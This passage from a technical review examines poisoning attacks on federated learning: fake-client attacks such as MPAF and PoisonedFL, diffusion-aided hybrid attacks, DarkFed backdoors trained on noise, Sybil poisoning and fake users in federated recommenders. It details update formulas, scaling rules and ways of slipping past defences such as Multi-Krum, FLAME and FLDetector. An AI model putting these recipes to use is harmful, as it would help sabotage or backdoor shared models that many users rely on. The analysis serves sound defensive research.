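FedGraM's lead over Multi-Krum and FLAME is small, and an attacker who knows the method can evade it. When Wu and colleagues had malicious clients train models that spread all representations apart regardless of class, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 22.0% when data was distributed nearly evenly. Applying Trimmed Mean to the remaining models restored it to 72.3%. Multi-Krum has a comparable weakness. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 15.3% under MinSum, which uses knowledge of honest updates to stay close to them.

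FLTrust's poor figures are weak evidence about MPAF, because FLTrust also reached only 34.7% on CIFAR-10 when the malicious clients merely mislabelled their data, an attack that left plain averaging at 71.3%. Wu and colleagues suggest that the server's own model, which trains in every round, is a poor standard for judging clients that take part only occasionally.

FLTrust does better in the tests in *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026), where in most cases every client takes part in every round. *XFED* compares ten aggregation rules and defences in eight combinations of dataset, model and client population, with 20% fake clients. Under MPAF, FLTrust lost 4 to 10 points, while plain averaging lost 65 to 90. Multi-Krum lost 0.4 to 7 points in seven of the combinations but 16.6 in the eighth, which the paper doesn't explain.

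### Why the results for Trimmed Mean differ

Trimmed Mean did much better in some of these tests than in the original ones. On Fashion-MNIST, Mouri and colleagues report a loss of only 1.5 points with 20% fake clients, whereas Cao and Gong's model lost 17 points with half as many, even at the best clipping limit. Across the eight combinations, Trimmed Mean's losses ranged from 1.5 to 24.2 points.

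The spread of honest updates probably explains part of the difference. Mouri and colleagues gave their 40 Fashion-MNIST clients similar mixes of classes, and each client would have 1,500 images if the data were divided equally. Cao and Gong's 1,000 clients had uneven mixes and an average of 60 images each. Small, uneven samples make honest updates vary more, so Trimmed Mean can err by more. Purchase also fits this explanation, even though its data were divided evenly, because each client had only 180 records covering 100 classes.

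Wu and colleagues' results also support this. Under MPAF on CIFAR-10, Trimmed Mean trailed FedGraM by 12.6 points, and the gap grew to 19.0 points as the data became more uneven. However, the two Fashion-MNIST experiments also used different models and numbers of clients, and neither paper isolates the cause.

### How far the results reach

The models in these experiments are small. Cao and Gong's Purchase network has about 718,000 parameters, roughly half as many as the 2019 Gboard model. Later tests use larger image classifiers, but none of the four papers tests MPAF on a language model.

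Cao and Gong also suggest using a base model with a backdoor, which the global model would then inherit, but they didn't test this. It would be harder than ruining the model, because the global model would have to end up close to w′ rather than overshoot it. To choose a suitable λ, the attacker would need some knowledge of the learning rate and of the fake clients' share in each round.

The later results may understate what an attacker with only fake clients could do. Wu and colleagues were promoting a defence, Mouri and colleagues were promoting a rival attack, and neither group tried to adapt MPAF to the rules it failed against.

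However, all these experiments start after the fake clients have been accepted. Mouri and colleagues consider client verification a serious obstacle to fake clients, so they designed their attack for compromised devices instead.

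## PoisonedFL: pushing in the same direction every round

Cao and Gong thought the random and history attacks failed because their updates kept changing direction, so they designed MPAF to aim every update at the same bad model. Xie and colleagues found that MPAF's updates keep changing direction too. In response, they designed PoisonedFL, in which the attacker chooses a direction for each parameter at the start and pushes that way in every round. Like MPAF, PoisonedFL needs only the global models that the server sends to the fake clients.

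### How repeated pushes cancel out

Xie and colleagues measure changes of direction with the flipping rate, which is the fraction of parameters for which a fake client's update changes sign from the previous round, averaged over the fake clients. If the fake clients drew new random signs every round, the flipping rate would be about 50%.

On MNIST, with Trimmed Mean and a fake ratio of 20%, MPAF's flipping rate stayed above 35% throughout training. Xie and colleagues also measured the Fang attack, giving it access to the local models of all the genuine clients taking part. In each round, this attack searches for the update that will move the aggregate furthest from its honest value. For nearly 1,000 rounds its flipping rate was about 10%, and the global model had a high error rate. The flipping rate then rose, exceeding 40% in roughly the last 1,500 rounds, and the model became accurate again.

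MPAF can change direction because the sign of its update depends on which side of the target a parameter is on. Suppose a parameter is 0.098 in the global model and 0.100 in the attacker's base model. If the scaling factor is one million, the fake clients send 2,000. Trimmed Mean limits the effect but might still raise the parameter by 0.003, to 0.101. The fake clients then send −1,000, and the parameter goes back down. Both updates are far outside the honest range, so MPAF pushes just as hard near the target as far from it, and the parameter moves back and forth.

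If every parameter reached its target, the model would be useless and the reversals wouldn't matter. But many parameters are probably close to zero in both a trained network and a random one, so moving them to their targets does little harm. The honest clients' updates work against the pushes on parameters that matter more.

A simple calculation shows how much an attacker loses through reversals. Suppose that each push moves a parameter by one unit. Over 6,000 rounds, pushes in a constant direction would move it 6,000 units. If the direction instead reversed at random between rounds with probability f, the parameter would typically end up about

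√(6,000 · (1 − f) / f)

units from where it started. That is 232 units for a flipping rate of 10%, 106 for 35% and 77 for 50%. The calculation ignores the honest clients, who push back against any attack.

Reversals in direction don't protect a server that uses plain averaging. In the earlier example of MPAF overshooting its target, nearly every sign would flip each round, but each push would be about 98 times as large as the one before, so consecutive pushes could not cancel out.

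### A random direction chosen in advance

PoisonedFL relies on the observation that a trained model becomes inaccurate if its parameters move far enough in a random direction. Xie and colleagues checked this by adding more and more noise along one random direction to an accurate model trained on the Purchase dataset. The attacker therefore doesn't need to aim for a particular bad model, so there is no target to overshoot.

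Before the attack starts, the attacker draws a sign vector s, which contains +1 or −1 for each parameter with equal probability. Ideally, the attacker would plan all the updates together so that the model's total change along s was as large as possible. This would require knowledge of future honest updates, so Xie and colleagues try to maximise the change along s one round at a time. Every selected fake client sends the same update:

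g = k(t) ⊙ s

Here k(t) is a list of nonnegative magnitudes, and ⊙ multiplies each magnitude by the matching sign in s. If s is (+1, −1, +1) and k(t) is (0.2, 0.5, 0.1), the fakes send (0.2, −0.5, 0.1). The magnitudes change from round to round, but the fakes always push the second parameter down and the other two up, so the flipping rate is zero.

The particular signs the attacker draws make little difference. In six runs on CIFAR-10 with different sign vectors, the final error rate was between 88.2% and 90.0% under FLTrust and between 80.7% and 86.6% under FLAME.

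### Dividing the push among the parameters

The attacker splits k(t) into two parts:

k(t) = λ(t) · v(t)

The vector v(t) has length 1 and sets how the push is divided among the parameters. The scaling factor λ(t) sets the length of the whole update.

For v(t), the attacker wants the pattern of magnitudes found in honest updates but can see only their effect on the global model. Let Δ be the latest global change, w(t−1) − w(t−2), which mixes honest and fake contributions. The attacker scales the previous fake update to the same length as Δ, subtracts it and ignores the signs of the result:

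v(t) is proportional to | Δ − (‖Δ‖ / ‖k(t−1)‖) · k(t−1) ⊙ s |

Suppose that a model has two parameters, s is (+1, −1) and the fakes last sent (40, −30), in thousandths. The global model then changed by (3, 4), which has a length of 5. Scaled to the same length, the fake update is (4, −3). Subtracting this from the global change leaves (−1, 7), so the magnitudes are 1 and 7, or 0.14 and 0.99 after scaling to length 1. Nearly all of the push now goes to the second parameter, which moved the wrong way, and little goes to the first, which moved the way the attacker wanted.

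This is only a rough estimate of the honest contribution. If the server rejected every fake update in the previous round, the attacker subtracts updates that were never included. The estimate still helps against some defences. When Xie and colleagues tried a version that pushed every parameter equally hard, it did much worse against Multi-Krum and FLTrust, though about as well against several others.

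### Testing whether the attack is working

The attacker ties the length of the update to the size of the latest global change:

λ(t) = c(t) · ‖Δ‖

The factor c starts at 8. In the example, the fakes would send an update of length 40, which is (5.7, −39.6).

Individual honest updates are longer than their average because they partly cancel when averaged, so a fake update eight times as long as the last global change may not stand out. If the 120 honest updates in a round pointed in unrelated directions, each would be about √120, or 11, times as long as their average. Real updates share some direction, so the true ratio is lower, and the attacker doesn't know it. PoisonedFL therefore starts with a high c and reduces it if the fake updates seem to have no effect.

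To test whether the attack is working, the attacker adds up the global model's changes over the past 50 rounds and counts the parameters that moved in the direction given by s. If the server had filtered out every fake update, each parameter would match s with probability ½, and the number of matches would follow a binomial distribution. The attacker concludes that the attack is working if the probability of getting at least the observed number of matches by chance is at most 1%.

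For a model with 10,000 parameters, chance produces 5,000 matches on average, with a standard deviation of √10,000 / 2 = 50. The 1% threshold is about 2.33 standard deviations above the average, so 5,117 matches, or 51.2%, are enough. With fewer matches, the attacker multiplies c by 0.7 and never raises it again. Seven reductions bring c from 8 to about 0.66, and Xie and colleagues set a minimum of 0.5.

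The required percentage falls as the model grows. For a model with 1.4 million parameters, the size of Gboard's in 2019, 50.1% would be enough. A positive result therefore means only that some of the fakes' influence is reaching the model. A negative result is also ambiguous once the attack has had some success, because honest clients then tend to push the parameters back against s, which reduces the number of matches even if the server filters nothing.

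### The main experiments

Xie and colleagues tested PoisonedFL on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, Purchase, CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST. They used 1,200 genuine clients and 240 fake ones (20% of the genuine number), and the server selected 10% of all clients in each round. They tested it against Median, Trimmed Mean, Multi-Krum, norm clipping, FLTrust, FLAME, FLCert and FLDetector, with plain averaging for comparison.

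The paper compares PoisonedFL with seven other attacks. MPAF and the random attack had no information about genuine clients. The other five had access to every genuine client's updates, and two of those also had access to the aggregation rule. The table shows some of the error rates, meaning the percentage of test inputs that the final model got wrong. Random guessing gives an error rate of 90% on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 99% on Purchase.

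| Dataset and defence | No attack | Best attack with access to genuine updates | MPAF | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum | 34.75% | 45.02% | 34.77% | 90.00% |
| CIFAR-10, norm clipping | 34.99% | 62.90% | 90.02% | 90.02% |
| CIFAR-10, FLTrust | 34.83% | 46.51% | 34.03% | 88.81% |
| MNIST, Trimmed Mean | 2.14% | 6.79% | 11.27% | 88.73% |
| FEMNIST, FLAME | 27.23% | 31.48% | 26.34% | 94.91% |
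| Purchase, Trimmed Mean | 8.35% | 70.02% | 35.05% | 53.86% |
| Purchase, FLAME | 12.25% | 22.46% | 11.95% | 28.09% |

PoisonedFL raised the error rate in all 45 combinations of dataset and aggregation method, and in 29 of them the final model was close to random guessing or worse. Five of those 29 used plain averaging, which MPAF and the random attack also defeat completely. The other 24 were among the 40 combinations that included a defence.

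The smallest increase was 15.84 points, on Purchase with FLAME. Purchase was also where an older attack most clearly beat PoisonedFL. The Fang attack produced an error rate of 70.02% under Trimmed Mean, but it had access to every genuine update.

Xie and colleagues also varied the fake ratio on CIFAR-10 from 1% to 20%. At 5%, or 60 fake clients, PoisonedFL broke every defence except Multi-Krum and FLAME. An average round of 126 clients included about six fakes at that setting. Even 1% is about a hundred times the 0.01% of clients that Shejwalkar and colleagues think an attacker could fully control in a production system.

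On CIFAR-10, PoisonedFL remained effective whether clients had similar or very different data. On Fashion-MNIST, Xie and colleagues varied the fraction of clients selected each round from 1% to 100% and saw almost no change in the attack's effectiveness. At 1%, a round has about 14 clients, and roughly 8% of rounds would contain no fakes.

Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the attack would be harder in cross-silo systems, and they leave defining a realistic attacker there to future work. They also expect an operator to abandon a model as badly damaged as those in their experiments, so the attack denies people a working model rather than giving them a subtly bad one.

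### Why the defences fail

In the eight-client MPAF example, the fake clients biased Trimmed Mean and Median even though neither result included a fake value. PoisonedFL shifts the result in the same direction every round, so the shifts add up.

Norm clipping also limits how far the fake clients can move the model in each round, but not over the whole of training. They make up 24 of the 144 clients in an average round and send identical updates, so with a clipping limit of M they can move the model by up to M/6 per round. Over 6,000 rounds, the total could reach 1,000 M if the honest clients' updates didn't counteract it.

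Against these three defences, the attacker hardly needs to control the size of the updates. Xie and colleagues replaced the adjustable scaling factor with a constant 100,000, and the attack did about as well as before. This version did much worse against Multi-Krum and FLDetector, which reject whole updates or whole clients rather than individual values.

Multi-Krum easily rejected MPAF's enormous updates, but PoisonedFL's are small enough to lie among the honest ones. They are also identical, which lowers their Multi-Krum scores. In a round with 120 genuine clients and 24 fakes, Multi-Krum scores each update by its distances to the 118 nearest others and keeps those with the lowest scores. For a fake update, 23 of those distances are zero. If the fake updates are as far from the honest ones as the honest ones are from one another, the fake updates' scores are about a fifth lower.

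On Purchase, 32% of the malicious updates got past Multi-Krum and 44% got past FLAME. Yet the error rate was 73.59% under Multi-Krum and only 28.09% under FLAME. The share of malicious updates accepted therefore can't fully explain the damage, and Xie and colleagues don't discuss the difference.

On Purchase, FLTrust gave malicious updates an average weight of 0.008 and honest ones 0.007, even though comparing each client's update with one that the server trains on clean data should make it harder to fool. At those weights, the 24 fakes in an average round would have nearly a fifth of the total influence, slightly more than their share of the clients. The fakes' weights also varied far more between rounds than the honest clients' did.

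Xie and colleagues ran FLCert with ten random groups, each with about 24 fake clients and 120 genuine ones, and trained each group's model with Median. Since PoisonedFL can ruin one of these models, it can ruin most of the ten, so FLCert's vote among them doesn't help. FLDetector looks for clients whose updates are inconsistent over time, and it classified every PoisonedFL client as genuine on all five datasets.

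Xie and colleagues also tried a defence designed specifically against PoisonedFL. Because the attack makes the model's total change very large, the server can shrink that change to a fixed length b at the end of training:

w(T) ← w(0) + b · (w(T) − w(0)) / ‖w(T) − w(0)‖

On Purchase with Median, this lowered the error rate, but it stayed high for every value of b they tried. Shrinking the change doesn't alter its direction, which the attacker chose at random. They also designed two detectors that look for the fake clients' constant signs and identical updates, but small changes to PoisonedFL were enough to evade both.

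### Weaker results in an independent test

Mouri and colleagues tested PoisonedFL independently, and in their experiments several of the same defences withstood it. The table compares the percentage points of accuracy lost in the two sets of experiments:

| Defence | MNIST, Xie and colleagues | MNIST, Mouri and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Xie and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Mouri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
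| Median | 81.8 | 8.3 | 55.5 | 38.2 |
| Trimmed Mean | 86.6 | 14.0 | 55.3 | 50.9 |
| Multi-Krum | 73.2 | 4.7 | 55.3 | 3.5 |
| FLTrust | 85.2 | 7.2 | 54.0 | 6.1 |
| FLAME | 85.7 | 3.6 | 42.6 | 8.9 |

Training time may explain part of the difference. Mouri and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 model for 255 rounds, whereas Xie and colleagues trained theirs for 10,000. PoisonedFL relies on accumulating small changes, and 255 rounds contain only five 50-round periods in which to test whether its updates are getting past the defence. This fits the CIFAR-10 results, where Trimmed Mean still failed badly but the defences that filter or weight whole updates remained effective. Against those defences, the attacker needs time to find an update size that works.

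It doesn't explain everything. The two groups also used different models and numbers of clients, and most of Mouri and colleagues' clients had similar data. The similar data is unlikely to be the main cause, because Xie and colleagues found PoisonedFL just as effective on CIFAR-10 when clients' data was evenly mixed. Neither group tested the causes separately.

Most of Mouri and colleagues' experiments also simulate the cross-silo setting, for which PoisonedFL was not intended. On two datasets, they simulated something closer to a phone network, with 50,000 clients and 500 selected each round. On one of these, the handwritten-character dataset EMNIST, accuracy fell by 22.2 points under Trimmed Mean and 20.4 under Multi-Krum, but only 6.1 under FLAME and 2.0 under FLTrust. Multi-Krum did much worse than in their CIFAR-10 test, but its loss of accuracy was still far smaller than the collapse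 Xie and colleagues report.

Mouri and colleagues also tested defences that Xie and colleagues had not. FreqFed lost at most 6.8 points to PoisonedFL in any of the eight combinations of dataset, model and client population. SignGuard lost no more than 8.4 points in six of them but about 40 in the other two.

Neither group is a neutral judge of PoisonedFL, because each was promoting its own attack. Xie and colleagues released their code with the 2025 conference version of their paper, so other researchers could run the attack for thousands of rounds in Mouri and colleagues' settings to test whether the defences still hold.

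### Later attacks

Mouri and colleagues' attack, XFED, also uses past global models to set the size of its updates, but it has no fixed direction. Each malicious client trains honestly on its own data, then subtracts from the resulting update a vector of length μ that points the same way. If the honest update has length 1 and μ is 3, the client sends the honest update reversed and doubled.

To choose μ, the attacker records how much each parameter has changed in every round so far. For each parameter, XFED takes the median change and adds four times the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few extreme rounds barely affect. The length of the resulting vector is μ.

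In their CIFAR-10 test, XFED lowered accuracy by 67.5 points under FLAME and 21.9 under Multi-Krum, compared with 8.9 and 3.5 for PoisonedFL. Under FreqFed, which had withstood PoisonedFL, XFED lowered accuracy by 30 to 81 points across the eight combinations. But XFED needs real data to compute an honest update, so an attacker with only fake clients can't use it in this form.

*Stealth by Conformity* (2025) describes another attack that adjusts itself during training. The malicious client optimises its update both to damage the model and to resemble ordinary updates. A feedback signal changes the balance between these two goals, much as the binomial test changes c in PoisonedFL. In the paper's experiments, the attack defeated all nine robust aggregation rules tested, including rules that work parameter by parameter, by distance and by clustering.

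### Newer defences

Several newer defences check whether a client's updates change in a plausible way over time. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SecureAFL*, propose one for asynchronous federated learning, in which the server changes the global model as soon as any client replies. Fang is a co-author of this paper too. When a client replies, the server compares the new update with the client's previous one:

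factor = ‖new update − previous update‖ / ‖change in the global model between them‖

A high factor means the client's update changed a lot although the global model changed little. The server rejects the update if its factor is above the 80th percentile of all factors recorded so far. It then uses the other clients' past updates to estimate what they would have sent, and combines everything with a robust rule such as Median.

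On CIFAR-10, SecureAFL kept the error rate at 35% or lower under all ten attacks that Gao and colleagues tried, compared with 23% without an attack. PoisonedFL was not among the ten, and SecureAFL's filter seems poorly suited to stopping it, because the filter checks for abrupt changes, while PoisonedFL repeats the same signs and adjusts its magnitudes to how the global model moves. If the fake updates passed the filter, the server would combine them with Median, which PoisonedFL defeated in Xie and colleagues' experiments. SecureAFL also needs a history for each client, which a server that trains on anonymous phones doesn't have.

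*When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026) uses a similar idea in a defence called Fed-ADR. The server predicts each client's update from earlier rounds and measures the gap between the prediction and the actual update. It then groups clients by their average gap over several rounds and excludes the suspicious group. PoisonedFL is hard to detect with any check of this kind because its updates are consistent by design.

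Many tests of new defences are easy, so reports of their success need careful reading. In *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 50 defence papers and found that about 30% used only MNIST, a dataset they consider naturally robust, and that 40% used simplistic attacks. Small simulations are also a problem. *FedFG* (2026) reports higher accuracy than six other defences under several attacks, including MPAF, but it simulates only ten clients, so a malicious share of 10% is a single client.

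A shared benchmark could help settle the disagreement over PoisonedFL. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) built one in *SoK* with 15 attacks and 17 defences, chosen mainly from frequently cited papers, but it includes neither PoisonedFL nor MPAF.

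## Fake clients supplied with real or synthetic data

MPAF and PoisonedFL work without training data, but data gives an attacker more options. By training on it, the attacker can estimate what honest updates look like in a given round and how much they vary. This helps the attacker estimate how far a malicious update can differ from them before an aggregation rule rejects it. The attacker can also pursue a more specific goal than making the model useless, such as planting a backdoor. Some attackers take the data from a few hijacked devices. Others generate it or use unrelated images, and in one attack random noise is enough.

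### The hybrid attack

In Mozaffari and colleagues' hybrid attack, the attacker trains a diffusion model on data copied from a few compromised clients. The model learns to turn random noise into new images that resemble this data. In their experiments, the researchers train the model on each class separately and generate five images per class for every fake client. They divide the images unevenly among the fake clients to imitate real users' data.

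In each round, the attacker picks 25 fakes at random and trains the current global model honestly on each one's synthetic images. The resulting updates stand in for the honest updates that the attacker can't see. If b is their average and ω is a direction that harms the model, every malicious client sends

g = b + γω

The attacker chooses γ to suit the server's aggregation rule. For Multi-Krum, it is the largest value at which the rule would still select all the malicious updates. For Median and Trimmed Mean, it is the value that moves the aggregate furthest from b. For norm clipping, the attacker also scales the update to the server's limit.

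The attacker must therefore know the aggregation rule, which MPAF and PoisonedFL don't require. The attacker doesn't need compromised clients if good public data exists for the same task.

### What the data costs

Mozaffari and colleagues estimate the cost for a botnet of devices such as traffic cameras and routers. They assume that control of a device costs $1 and that 1% of the devices run the target application and so hold useful data. Botnet owners generally don't know which applications their devices run, so an attacker has to buy about 100 devices to get one with the application. The table gives the number of devices needed for m malicious clients, where m′ is the number of compromised clients in the hybrid attack:

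| Attack | Devices to buy | Cost of 100 malicious clients |
|---|---|---|
| Fake clients only | m | $100 |
| Hybrid | max(100m′, m) | $100 with one compromised client, $300 with three |
| Compromised clients only | 100m | $10,000 |

The hybrid attacker can also install the application on the devices that lack it and load them with synthetic data. If m is at least 100m′, the real data adds nothing to the price.

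This result depends on the cost model treating every fake client as a purchased device, which is odd because the researchers describe fake clients as emulators elsewhere in the paper. If a fake instead cost $0.10, the average price of a phone verification in the United Kingdom, 112 fakes would cost about $11, while finding one device with the application would still cost about $100. Using real data would then make the attack about nine times as expensive, though still far cheaper than compromising 100 clients.

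The formula also doesn't account for chance. An attacker who buys 100 devices has a 63% chance of getting at least one with the application, and would need about 300 for a 95% chance. Nor does the formula include the work of installing the application and getting each device accepted by the server. However, a hijacked camera is real hardware, so it might pass a check that an emulator would fail.

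### Results of the hybrid attack

The table shows the highest accuracy that the CIFAR-10 model reached with a malicious share of 10%. The norm-clipping limit is 0.5.

| Attack | Cost | Median | Trimmed Mean | Multi-Krum | Norm clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.05% | 83.66% | 83.44% | 78.86% |
| 112 fakes | $112 | 49.04% | 43.88% | 82.12% | 52.52% |
| 1 compromised, 110 fakes | $111 | 33.53% | 29.42% | 48.24% | 49.46% |
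| 5 compromised, 106 fakes | $500 | 33.48% | 27.89% | 35.65% | 44.79% |
| 100 compromised | $10,000 | 33.10% | 27.33% | 34.15% | 41.73% |

Under Median, the attacker did almost as much damage with one compromised client as with 100, and the 0.4-point difference is smaller than the variation between runs. Multi-Krum lost only 1.32 points to fake clients without data, but 35.2 points to the hybrid attack with one compromised client and 49.29 points to 100 compromised clients. With three compromised clients, at a cost of $300, the loss was 46.74 points.

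The one compromised client had very little data, with a single picture of an aeroplane and none of cats, frogs or trucks. The diffusion model memorised the aeroplane and only added some randomness. At least against Median, the attack evidently doesn't need good synthetic images.

The attack did much less damage on FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters. When 10% of clients were malicious, a hybrid attack with four compromised clients and 374 fakes lowered accuracy by 4.72 points under Median and 4.63 under Multi-Krum. Synthetic data was also a poorer substitute for real data when there were more attackers. When 30% of clients were malicious, four compromised clients and 1,452 fakes lowered accuracy under Multi-Krum by 25.22 points, compared with 39.62 for 1,020 compromised clients.

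The comparison between fake clients with and without data is not entirely fair, because those without data use MPAF, while the hybrid and compromised attackers adapt their updates to the aggregation rule. Some of the 34-point gap under Multi-Krum may therefore come from the better attack rather than the data. PoisonedFL, which also uses no data, reduced a CIFAR-10 model to random guessing under Multi-Krum, although with more fake clients and much longer training.

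### Why copies of real data work badly

Mozaffari and colleagues also tested whether the attacker needs a generative model at all. With five compromised clients and 106 fakes, they gave the fakes either exact copies of the stolen images or new images from one of two generators. DCGAN is an older type of generator, in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. The figures are percentage points of accuracy lost on CIFAR-10:

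| Data given to the fakes | Median | Trimmed Mean | Multi-Krum | Norm clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the stolen images | 10.96 | 9.62 | 6.52 | 5.07 |
| Images from DCGAN | 41.33 | 54.72 | 43.51 | 29.45 |
| Images from the diffusion model | 42.57 | 55.77 | 47.79 | 34.07 |

Copied data did much worse than either kind of synthetic data. Except under Multi-Krum, it even did worse than MPAF, which uses no data.

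The researchers explain that fakes with copied data produce updates that are too similar to one another. The attacker uses these updates to estimate how much honest updates vary, so the similarity probably makes the attack too cautious. Suppose that honest clients propose values from 1 to 8 for a parameter, but fakes trained on copied data produce values between 4.4 and 4.6. A malicious value of 4.7 would look extreme to the attacker, even though it would be ordinary among the honest values.

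The choice of generator mattered much less, but it may affect how easily a defender can spot the poisoning. *PCDM* (2026) says that the consistency of images from generative adversarial networks, such as DCGAN, could be a sign of poisoned data. It presents a diffusion model built for poisoning, with a setting that controls the harmful content of each image. In the paper's experiments, this model did more damage than earlier generators and produced fewer statistical anomalies.

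### Backdoors from unrelated images and noise

A backdoor attack usually needs examples from the task so that the model can learn the hidden behaviour without losing its ordinary accuracy. *DarkFed* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2024) removes this requirement. Its attacker runs emulated fake clients and knows nothing about the genuine clients' data or updates, or about the server's defence.

One reason to use fake clients is that backdoor attacks need a substantial share of clients to be malicious. Against norm clipping, 3DFed, a leading earlier backdoor attack, succeeded 98.71% of the time when 20% of clients were malicious, but only 0.52% of the time when 1% were. An attacker can emulate the additional clients, but emulation doesn't provide the data to train them on.

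In DarkFed, each fake client instead trains on a shadow dataset unrelated to the task. For a model that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs, the shadow dataset might be pictures of traffic signs. The fake client adds a trigger pattern to some of the pictures and trains the model to assign them the attacker's chosen class. It also trains the model to match the current global model's outputs on the unaltered pictures, so it doesn't need their correct labels.

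This works even with images of random noise, because the backdoor links a trigger to a class and the rest of the image matters little. In a preliminary test on a single CIFAR-10 model, Li and colleagues used noise images to implant the backdoor. The trigger worked 98.36% of the time and ordinary accuracy was 88.90%, almost the same as with genuine CIFAR-10 images (100% and 89.17%). With less varied noise, the trigger worked 79.63% of the time.

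An update trained only for these two goals would be easy to detect. DarkFed therefore adds three penalties to the training objective:

- The first grows with the length of the update, so the fake stays within the limits of norm clipping.
- The second controls the angle between the update and a forecast of the next change in the global model, which the attacker extrapolates from past rounds.
- The third controls the angles between the fakes' own updates, so that the fakes don't look coordinated.

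For both angles, the attacker aims for the cosine similarity typical of honest updates. Li and colleagues set this target to zero, a right angle, because earlier research found that honest updates are nearly at right angles to one another after the first few rounds. PoisonedFL's fake clients, by contrast, all send the same update.

The main experiments used 100 clients, 20 of them fake, and the server selected 20 clients in each round. On CIFAR-10, with traffic signs as the shadow dataset, the trigger worked at least 98.5% of the time under plain averaging, norm clipping, FLAME, one other defence, and FoolsGold, which gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble one another. Ordinary accuracy stayed within a percentage point of its original value, and the backdoor took about 20 rounds to plant. With random noise as the shadow dataset, the success rate was close to 90%. With only five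 fakes among the 100 clients, the success rate was at least 94.3% under FLAME on all three image datasets tested.

These experiments start with a pre-trained model already about 90% accurate on CIFAR-10. The researchers argue that an attacker only needs to plant a backdoor when training is nearly finished. That is reasonable for an attacker who can wait, but the experiments don't show whether a backdoor planted early would survive thousands of rounds of honest training. The researchers also didn't test Median, Trimmed Mean or Multi-Krum.

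An attacker may not need many clients if the trigger is good enough. *DOPA* (2025) describes a backdoor attack from a single client that has no access to other clients' data. The attacker simulates several ways training might proceed and designs a trigger that works in all of them.

### Sybils that train normally on altered images

Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sybil-based Virtual Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, use real data from compromised clients to make the model confuse two particular classes. By default, the attacker wants the model to classify the digit 1 as a 7. The attacker first relabels the compromised clients' 1s as 7s and trains a target model that makes this mistake but still recognises the other digits.

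The attacker then alters 32 images of real 7s on each compromised client. Let w(t) be the global model, w* the target model and G the gradient that results from training on the altered images. The attacker changes the pixels to minimise

1 − cos(w(t) − w*, G)

Training moves a model against its gradient, so when the two directions match, ordinary training on these images pulls the global model towards w*. The Sybils receive the altered images, still labelled as 7s, and train on them normally. Unlike an MPAF update, a Sybil's update therefore comes from real training.

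The experiments heavily favor the attacker. Of 50 original clients, 20 are compromised, and each of those creates five Sybils, so 120 of the 150 clients (80%) are malicious. All clients take part in every round. The server uses no robust aggregation rule, but it weights clients by dataset size, so the malicious clients may have less influence than their 80% share would imply.

The attack ran for the last 50 rounds of training. With very unevenly distributed data, it made the model misclassify 92.42% of the targeted images on MNIST, 80.43% on Fashion-MNIST and 63.74% on CIFAR-10. Adding compromised clients helped the attack more than adding Sybils, because each compromised client brought new data for the target model. This supports the finding from the hybrid attack that extra clients add little if they only repeat the same information. It is hard to say how well the attack would work with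 a realistic share of malicious clients.

### Fake users in recommender systems

Attackers have long registered fake users on recommender systems that store data centrally and given them ratings that favour a product. *Shilling Recommender Systems by Generating Side-feature-aware Fake User Profiles* (2025) notes that most attacks on federated recommenders instead tamper with the updates that clients send.

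A typical federated recommender represents each user and item with a list of numbers called an embedding. Each user's embedding and ratings stay on their device. The server stores the item embeddings and sends them to the devices, which return changes to them based on the user's ratings. The system recommends the items whose embeddings best match the user's.

*Poisoning Federated Recommender Systems with Fake Users* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents PoisonFRS, an attack that promotes one item of the attacker's choice. The attacker has no ratings and knows only the item embeddings that the server sends to every user. The paper shares an author, Gong, with the MPAF and PoisonedFL papers.

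The attacker begins by guessing which items are popular. Most items in a large catalogue are unpopular, so the average embedding should resemble an unpopular item's. The attacker takes the inner product of each item's embedding with this average and selects the five items with the lowest results. If v₁ to v₅ are their embeddings, the target for the promoted item is

v′ = λ · (v₁ + … + v₅) / 5

The factor λ, normally 10, makes the item score higher than the popular items it imitates. In each round, every fake user sends the difference between v′ and the item's current embedding. This pulls a single item towards a chosen embedding, much as MPAF pulls the whole model towards a chosen model. The fake users also send changes for 59 other items, mainly as camouflage, since the number of these items had little effect on the results.

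Yin and colleagues promoted the least-rated item in each of four datasets. The percentages in the table are the share of genuine users who had never interacted with the item but now had it among their top five recommendations. Without an attack, the share was zero. The fakes made up 0.03% of users:

| Dataset | Users | Approximate number of fakes | Plain averaging | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
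| Steam (video games) | 3,753 | 1 | 98% | 98% |
| Yelp (local businesses) | 14,575 | 4 | 72% | 71% |
| MovieLens-10M (films) | 69,878 | 21 | 99% | 38% |
| MovieLens-20M (films) | 138,493 | 42 | 99% | 99% |

With 0.05% fake clients, the figure for MovieLens-10M under Median also rose to 99%. These percentages of fake clients are far smaller than those in the MPAF and PoisonedFL experiments, and 0.03% is only three times the share of clients that Shejwalkar and colleagues think an attacker could fully control.

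This small number of fakes is enough because they compete only with the users who send changes for the same item. The average business in the Yelp dataset has 22 ratings, and the promoted item has the fewest of all. If three genuine users and seven fakes send changes for an item, the median is a fake value, even if the system has thousands of genuine users. Genuine users also send changes for some items they haven't rated, so the fakes won't always have a majority. *Preventing the Popular Item Embedding Based Attack in Federated Recommendations* (2025) explains why clipping and filtering fail in the same way. Its defence adds two terms to the training objective on genuine users' devices, to counteract attempts to make an item look popular or to imitate users.

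Attacks that use more information did worse in these tests. FedRecAttack, which requires access to some of the genuine ratings, reached 19% of users on Yelp with 0.03% fakes. PSMU, which trains each fake user on randomly generated ratings, failed completely under both plain averaging and Median. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the sparseness of the data, since random ratings are unlikely to resemble anyone's real tastes. As with the copied images in the hybrid attack, attacks using unrepresentative data did worse than those using none.

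The researchers also claim that the server can't detect PoisonFRS, but their evidence is weak. They show that genuine and fake updates overlap in a two-dimensional plot and that a fake user doesn't change a suspicious number of items. Neither result tests an actual detector. The fake users send identical changes for the promoted item, which a server could look for, although adding random noise to those changes didn't weaken the attack. An operator could also notice a product that almost nobody has rated suddenly appearing in most users' recommendations.

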